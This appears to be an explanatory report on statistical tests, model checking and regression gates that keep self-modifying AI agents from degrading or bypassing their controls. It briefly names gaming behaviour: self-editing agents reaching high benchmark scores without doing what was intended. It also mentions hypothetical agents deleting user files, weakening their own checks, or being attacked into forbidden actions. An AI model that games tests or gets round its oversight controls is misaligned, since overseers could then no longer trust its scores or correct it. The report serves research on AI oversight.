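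A run of two attempts shows that the software can accept a change, train the next candidates from the new version, and then reject one, but not that the lifetime error rate is below 5%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take at least 59 independent lifetimes without a false acceptance. Neither decision was close, and a constant allowance of 0.05 would have led to the same decisions. The test also applies only to accuracy on that pool of images, not on new photographs.

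Wu and colleagues first posted the method in October 2025. The current version of the paper no longer counts several earlier acceptances as certified, because the confidence bounds shown for them were below zero and a promising average alone does not pass the test.

### Gradual decline through tolerable updates

Regulators of medical software faced this problem earlier. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; published in *Biometrics* in 2021) studies rules for approving updates automatically. Such rules usually tolerate a slight loss on one measure in return for a gain on another. If a test compares each update only with the previous one and tolerates a loss of 1 percentage point, ten updates can reduce accuracy from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule, a gradual decline that drug researchers call bio-creep.

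Feng and colleagues simulated a diagnostic program with a tolerance of 5 points. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures took turns. In another, the proposals improved for a while, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the final sensitivity, which is the share of ill patients the program identifies:

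| Rule | Steadily worse proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version with only the latest approved one allowed bio-creep, in which small losses add up over successive versions. Comparing with only the original prevented this, but the program could still lose most of its later improvements, because a new version only had to match the original. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems. As long as the test results are correct, no approved version can be more than one tolerance below the best earlier one on any measure.

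The strictest rule limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of 15 time steps, so the error allowance used by old tests becomes available again as they leave the window. Feng and colleagues chose a window because an error allowance that has to last forever leaves too little for later updates. They suggest that experts could do a full review every few years, with automatic approvals in between.

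The rule also failed when the better model kept changing over time. The approved model ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original. Wu and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness, because test results from today's data may not hold for next year's patients.

The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on its route for planned updates in August 2025. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for managing such updates, unrelated to the GPU monitor of the same name. The system compares each version with a fixed reference. In one constructed test, a sepsis model's sensitivity fell from 72.3% to 70.2%, still above the minimum of 66%, and the system referred the model for clinical review. The system scores every version on the same 4,067 patients, so the scores would become less reliable if developers started choosing updates by their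 results on those patients.

### Statistical gates for agents

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, extends Wu and colleagues' method to agents that change their own instructions and working limits. "Anytime-valid" means that the test allows repeated checks, as the betting test does. The allowance for attempt $k$ is

$$\frac{\delta_0}{3.39\, k \ln^2(k+1)},$$

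where $\delta_0$ is the total. Compared with Wu and colleagues' formula, the tenth attempt gets a little over half as much and the thousandth about six times as much. The constant matters. Sengupta points out that the more obvious choice of 2 would spend 1.69 times the total, which would turn a 5% limit into about 8.5%.

An agent's edits can also change the tasks it receives, for example if people give harder work to a better agent. Sengupta's gate therefore subtracts a penalty that depends on how much the edit changed the distribution of scores. The size of the penalty also depends on an estimate of how sensitive the tasks are to edits, and Sengupta says nobody has proved the whole combination safe.

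The gate accepts an edit if the lower bound on its gain, after the penalty, is no worse than a small permitted loss. Because the gate compares each edit only with the latest version, any permitted loss above zero brings back the risk of bio-creep. Sengupta left this gate out of the live software-engineering runs because it took too long, so the improvements in those runs, from 24 to 28 and from 29 to 34 tasks out of 52, are not evidence of how well the gate works.

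Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, consider agents that modify themselves to fix failures and may break something that used to work. Their rule for adopting a change requires a minimum gain on failed tasks and limits the average change on tasks that previously succeeded. If an agent fails 20% of its tasks and the limit is 0.05, changes on the successful tasks could lower its overall score by up to $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$, so the repairs must add more than that, plus a margin for measurement error.

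As the agent improves, the rule eventually rejects every change. Once the agent fails only 4% of tasks, the worst-case loss is 0.048, but repairing every failure would add only 0.04, so no change can pass. An agent may therefore stop improving because of how it checks its changes, even though better versions exist. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures a candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the worst, can still accept changes past this point.

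### Limiting the range of reachable models

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies what happens when an agent can keep enlarging the range of models it could become. The paper measures this range by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, if each classifier outputs yes wherever a polynomial in $x$ is positive, polynomials of degree 1 can label two points in every way but cannot label three points in a row yes, no, yes. Polynomials of degree $d$ can label $d+1$ points in every way, so the VC dimension grows whenever the agent raises the degree.

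Under a standard learning guarantee, a learner with enough examples will probably come close to the best classifier in its family, whatever distribution the data comes from. Their main theorem states that this guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if the set of all classifiers the agent can reach has a bounded VC dimension.

If the dimension is bounded, classical results give the number of examples needed. If it is unbounded, we can defeat any learner that sees $m$ examples:

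- Choose $2m$ inputs that the reachable classifiers can label in every possible way.
- Label each one by tossing a coin, and draw the learner's examples from them at random.
- The learner sees at most half of the inputs and can only guess the labels of the rest, so its expected error is at least 25%.
- One of the reachable classifiers makes no errors at all.

This works for every $m$, so no number of examples is enough.

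The limit has to apply to the whole family of versions, because the family can have unlimited capacity even if each version is simple. For example, each version could be a single fixed lookup table, which has a VC dimension of 0. But if the agent can switch to any table, the tables together can label any set of inputs in every possible way.

Wang and colleagues propose setting a limit on the family of models before looking at the validation data. The agent may adopt a model only if it is within the limit and reduces the validation error by a sufficient margin. The margin allows for chance errors in every model in the family at once, so the agent can use the same validation data many times, unlike with Wu and colleagues' method. If the true error starts at 30%, the best model in the family has a true error of 10%, and every change must reduce the true error by at least 1 percentage point,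 the agent can make at most 20 changes. This guarantee also depends on the agent being unable to weaken the rule.

Losing the theorem's guarantee doesn't mean that learning fails. Large neural networks often learn well with far more weights than training examples. Conversely, any agent with limited storage meets the theorem's condition, though this may not help much. Programs of up to one megabyte have a VC dimension of at most about 8 million. Ignoring constant factors, a margin of 1 percentage point would then require about 80 billion validation examples, so a useful limit has to be much tighter than the one set by the computer's memory.

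### A higher score and a safety property

Suppose an edit raises the share of tasks an agent completes from 70% to 72%, but makes it delete a user's files in one task in a thousand. If the score counts only completed tasks, a gate that tests for a higher score should accept the edit, and this would not be a false acceptance. Subtracting one point for each deletion would make little difference, because the edit would still gain 2 points per hundred tasks and lose only 0.1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not limit rare catastrophic losses.

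The designer can test the safety property separately, for example by requiring that the agent delete files in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the agent deletes no files during testing, the test needs about $10{,}000 \times \ln(1/\alpha_k)$ independent tasks, or 37,000 at the first attempt and 77,000 at the tenth. A candidate would have to pass both this test and the score test. Each test can use the full error allowance $\alpha_k$, because a candidate that fails either requirement can be adopted only if the test for that requirement wrongly passes it.

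The same fixed limit applies to every version, so small increases in the deletion rate cannot accumulate past it. If the original version met the limit, there is at least a 95% probability that every version the system ever adopts also meets it on tasks like those in the tests.

People may also need to revise the requirement itself. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) applies a lifetime error budget to successive versions of a specification. The procedure selects one proposed revision and fixes that revision's share of the budget before collecting the data used to certify it.

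A very low limit on the deletion rate is still weaker than a rule that the agent never deletes a user's files, and no number of clean tests can establish that the rate is zero. Withholding permission to delete those files would enforce the rule directly, as long as the agent could not change its own permissions.

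## Fixed invariant tests for software agents that edit themselves

Withholding a permission can enforce a simple rule such as "never delete a user's files". But people also want a coding agent to keep doing everything it did correctly before an edit, and permissions can't ensure that. Programmers check this with regression tests, which they rerun after every change to see whether it broke anything.

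This question is practical because at least one AI developer already relies on its own models for most of its code. Anthropic reported in a stock-market filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing doesn't define a contribution, and nobody outside the company has verified the internal records behind such figures, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Engineers still direct and review Claude's work, so Claude is not rewriting itself unsupervised. But as models write more code, reviewers have to rely more on automatic tests.

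### Keeping variants by benchmark score

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began their line of self-editing agents with a simple one, which had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each iteration then works like this:

- The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
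- The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code.
- The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the strongest agents attempt another 140.

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The agent had learned, for example, to replace part of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

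The archive preserves one property, that every agent in it can edit code, though this is checked on only ten tasks. An agent can still score lower than its parent, as two ancestors of the best agent did. Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep weaker agents because later improvements sometimes build on them, and a version of the system that always edited the latest agent did worse. This makes sense for a search, but anyone who switched to each new agent would sometimes have got a worse one.

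Even a rule that accepted only higher scores would let an edit break old abilities. An agent that goes from solving 50 tasks out of 100 to solving 55 may have gained 15 new tasks and lost 10 it used to solve. An agent can also reach a high score without doing what the benchmark's designers intended, as happened in some experiments in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

### Release gates

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) protects specific properties instead of a total score. The developer must write a feature's acceptance tests before writing the feature. Each release must pass its own tests and all earlier ones, and must preserve a small set of standing invariants. A change that an agent proposes to itself must therefore pass tests that the agent did not choose.

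Soni applied this to Antahkarana, a publicly available program for running agents. Its main invariant is that an agent can act only with permission. The language model may propose any action, but a control component assesses the risk of each proposal. If it allows the action, it issues a short-lived signed token that is valid only for that action. The code that carries out actions does nothing without a matching token. Two supporting invariants are that a token works only once and that an agent does nothing more after a supervisor stops it.

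To check these three invariants, Soni wrote a simplified model of the program and had a checker visit every state the model can reach. A much smaller model, made up for this explanation, shows how such a search works. The control component can allow or block one proposed action, and can issue a token after allowing it. The agent can act if the token is ready, and acting uses the token up. There are only five reachable states:

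| Verdict | Token | Actions so far |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Not issued | 0 |
| Blocked | Not issued | 0 |
| Allowed | Not issued | 0 |
| Allowed | Ready | 0 |
| Allowed | Used | 1 |

The invariants hold because no state contains a second action or an action without permission. If a fault leaves the token ready after the agent acts, the search finds a violation in four steps: allow, issue, act, act. The search visits states in order of how many steps they are from the start, so no counterexample is shorter than the first one it finds.

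Soni's model has 291 reachable states, and the three invariants hold in all of them. The search covered only these three, although the paper's summary table lists six invariants beside the number of states. The search takes seconds, so it can run after every code change.

A checker with a bug might report that everything is safe. If it stopped after the first state, for example, it would approve any model that starts safely. Soni therefore also gives the checker deliberately broken models, and the test suite fails unless the checker rejects them:

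| Deliberate fault | Steps in the shortest counterexample |
|---|---|
| An action can bypass the control component | 4 |
| An agent can act after the supervisor stops it | 8 |
| An agent can use a token twice | 5 |

This precaution is useful, takes little effort, and would suit almost any of the checkers in this report. It shows that the checker can detect these three faults, but not that it would detect faults nobody anticipated.

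### Does the model match the program?

The search examines the model, not the real program that the agent runs. Soni connects the two by recording what the program does and replaying the record, or trace, through the model, a method called trace conformance. If the program takes a step that the model doesn't allow, the test fails, and the developer has to correct the program or the model.

The model accepted one million legal synthetic traces, as it should have, and rejected a trace that Soni had written by hand to bypass the control component. Accepting the legal traces shows that the model isn't too strict, but only traces from the running program can reveal that the program does something the model forbids.

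Over six more releases, Soni then added features, including long-term memory and groups of agents, and reran the original checks each time. The checks always passed, and the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. Many of the new tests cover the new features, so the larger number doesn't mean that the original invariants were tested more thoroughly.

The search of the 291 states also adds little evidence that the invariants survived this growth, because its result depends only on the model and stays the same however the program changes, unless someone updates the model. Tests of the program itself, or traces of its behaviour, are needed to find out whether a new feature can bypass the control component.

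Soni tested the program directly with 432 attacks that tried to make a language model take forbidden actions, and none succeeded. If these were a random sample of possible attacks, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.7% would succeed. But real attackers adapt to the defence, so their attacks are not a random sample.

### Changes that the agent proposes

Antahkarana can also propose changes to its own safety policy. It may adopt a stricter rule without approval, but a human must approve any looser one. The program compares the old and new policies instead of trusting the proposal's description. This makes it an inductive invariant that the current policy is at least as strict as the last one a human approved. In one demonstration, the program lowered its risk-score threshold for notifying someone from 0.80 to 0.59.

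A policy that blocked every action would satisfy this invariant too, so the program also tests each proposal on stored cases and penalizes needless blocking. It rejects any proposal whose measured effect differs from the predicted one. Proposals can contain only changes to policy rules, so they cannot alter the tests used to evaluate them.

In a later experiment, a small model improved its own performance on a task, raising its accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. The gate accepted only changes that raised the number of correct answers and passed the attack tests. It rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy.

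This was a single run, and Soni does not give the number of questions. If there were ten, 70% means seven right answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is about 35% to 93%. The rejections show that the gate followed its rule in two easy cases, but they do not show that it can withstand a system that is good at finding weaknesses in tests.

The main reason for caution is that Soni wrote the program, the model, the broken variants and the tests. If Soni overlooked a way to act without a token, it is probably missing from both the model and the tests. Soni acknowledges that the results are self-graded, and had not finished the planned outside attack challenge or the trial in real use when the paper appeared. Anyone can rerun the published tests, but this would only confirm the reported numbers. Another team would learn more by building its own model of the program and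 designing its own attacks.

### Rules that an agent writes for itself

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower kind of self-modification on established benchmarks. The agent cannot change its code or weights, but after a failure it can write a rule for itself, such as "check a file's path before deleting the file". A gate that the agent cannot edit determines whether the rule stays in force for later tasks.

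The gate replays up to three stored failures like the one that prompted the rule, and up to two protected cases, which are sessions with at least one good score. Scores run from 0 to 1. If $\Delta_j(s)$ is the change in score $j$ when the agent repeats session $s$ with the new rule, the gate keeps the rule only if

$$\Delta_{\text{target}}(s) \ge 0.05 \;\text{ for some failure } s, \qquad \Delta_j(s) > -0.05 \;\text{ for every } j \text{ and every replayed } s.$$

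The gate therefore rejects a rule that raises the failed session's score from 0.3 to 0.8 but lowers a protected score from 0.9 to 0.6. It compares each new score with the one it recorded when it first stored the session. This helps prevent the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues found when each update only had to match the previous version.

Replay settled the fate of 803 rules:

| Result of replay | Number of rules |
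|---|---|
| Improved the failure without breaking the limit: kept | 420 |
| Improved the failure but made a protected case worse: rejected | 211 |
| Did not improve the failure: rejected | 172 |

Of the 631 rules that fixed their target problem, 211 caused a measurable loss elsewhere. A gate that tested only for the original failure would have kept all 211.

The true share of harmful rules could be higher, because the gate checks at most two protected cases at a time. The harness also stores only sessions in which it finds a failure, so a task the agent always does well never becomes a protected case. But some of the 211 losses may be due to chance, since agents behave differently from run to run and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a repeated replay gives the same verdict.

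Random variation is a problem for any regression test of an agent. An agent that passes each of 20 old cases 90% of the time will pass all 20 in only 12% of runs, so a rule that every old case must still pass would usually reject an exact copy of the current agent. The designer has to run each case several times or tolerate some failures, and either way the invariant becomes approximate.

The agent proposed 2,306 rules, so the gate used replay to judge only about a third of them. For the others, it used a weaker test, which counts how often the failure recurs in the next three sessions and includes no protected cases. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, replay was not possible, and the gate kept all 70 proposed rules.

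### Did the harness help?

Tayebati and colleagues ran 16 comparisons of the same agent with and without the harness, using four language models. The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. In the larger of those two, which covered 166 tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723.

They also measured how often an agent completed a task on all four attempts. This rate rose in 12 comparisons, stayed the same in 4 and never fell. However, it rose more than the first-attempt success rate in only three comparisons, so the harness did not particularly improve consistency. All runs used the same random seed. The rules an agent writes early affect which failures it meets later, so another seed could give rather different results.

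These comparisons do not show that the gate itself helped, because the agent with the harness also received notices about its failures and could write rules, unlike the other agent. A fairer comparison would let both agents write rules and give only one of them the gate. Tayebati and colleagues describe this experiment but have not run it. The harness also raised costs by 72% and made most tasks take several times as long.

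Rules that are harmless individually can do harm together. In one comparison, the agent with the harness started 0.017 ahead and ended 0.016 behind, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The harness also replays all stored sessions with all active rules, but this check flags only drops of at least 0.05 in a stored case, so it could not detect a smaller loss spread over tasks the harness had never stored.

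### Overfitting a fixed set of tests

A fixed regression set becomes less informative as an agent keeps using it, even if the agent never sees the tests. Suppose an edit breaks 2% of all tasks, and the set contains 50 tasks chosen at random. The edit passes with probability $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. If the agent tries five versions of the edit that each break a different 2%, the chance that at least one passes is 90%. The version that passes is as harmful as the others, but the tests don't cover the tasks it breaks.

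Every version still passes the 50 tests, but passing them says less and less about other tasks.

A designer can measure this gap with held-out tests, which are not used to choose the edits. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) split the 164 problems of a programming benchmark into 16 for training a predictor of which edits would help, 48 for choosing between agents, and 100 for the final measurement. Over twelve runs with GPT-4o, the starting agent solved an average of 81.2% of the held-out problems and the chosen agent solved 87.0%, so the improvement carried over to new problems of the same kind.

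Tests used to decide which edits to keep are no longer held out, even if the agent cannot see them. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), for example, describes a gate that requires an edit to repair the diagnosed tasks without worsening results on a separate set. This is better than testing only the repaired tasks, but repeatedly selecting edits this way can still overfit the agent to the separate set. Limiting that risk requires fresh tests or an error allowance that covers all attempts together.

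*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a research agent 99 times over eight days and kept a rewrite only if it raised a grade on data hidden from the agent being tested. It kept seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. This rule prevented the best grade from ever falling, so its rise alone does not show that the agent became better at other tasks.

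They therefore tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, and it beat the starting agent on all four. But on two of them, an agent from the middle of the run did better. The difference may be partly due to chance, since each task was run only a few times, but it shows why a rising selection score is not enough. Zhang and colleagues also tested on tasks not used in the search. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

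Property-based tests avoid part of this problem by generating new cases for every proposed edit, so the agent gains nothing by memorising old ones. For the function that applies changes to files, the tests checked that applying a change and then its reverse restored the original.

However, the generator and the rule are still fixed, and an agent can overfit them too. If the generator never produces an empty file, the agent can break the handling of empty files without failing a test. A function that does nothing also passes, because it leaves the original file unchanged, so the tests need a second rule that applying a change produces the file it describes. The suite should also include the inputs that caused past failures, since a random generator may take a very long time to produce them again.
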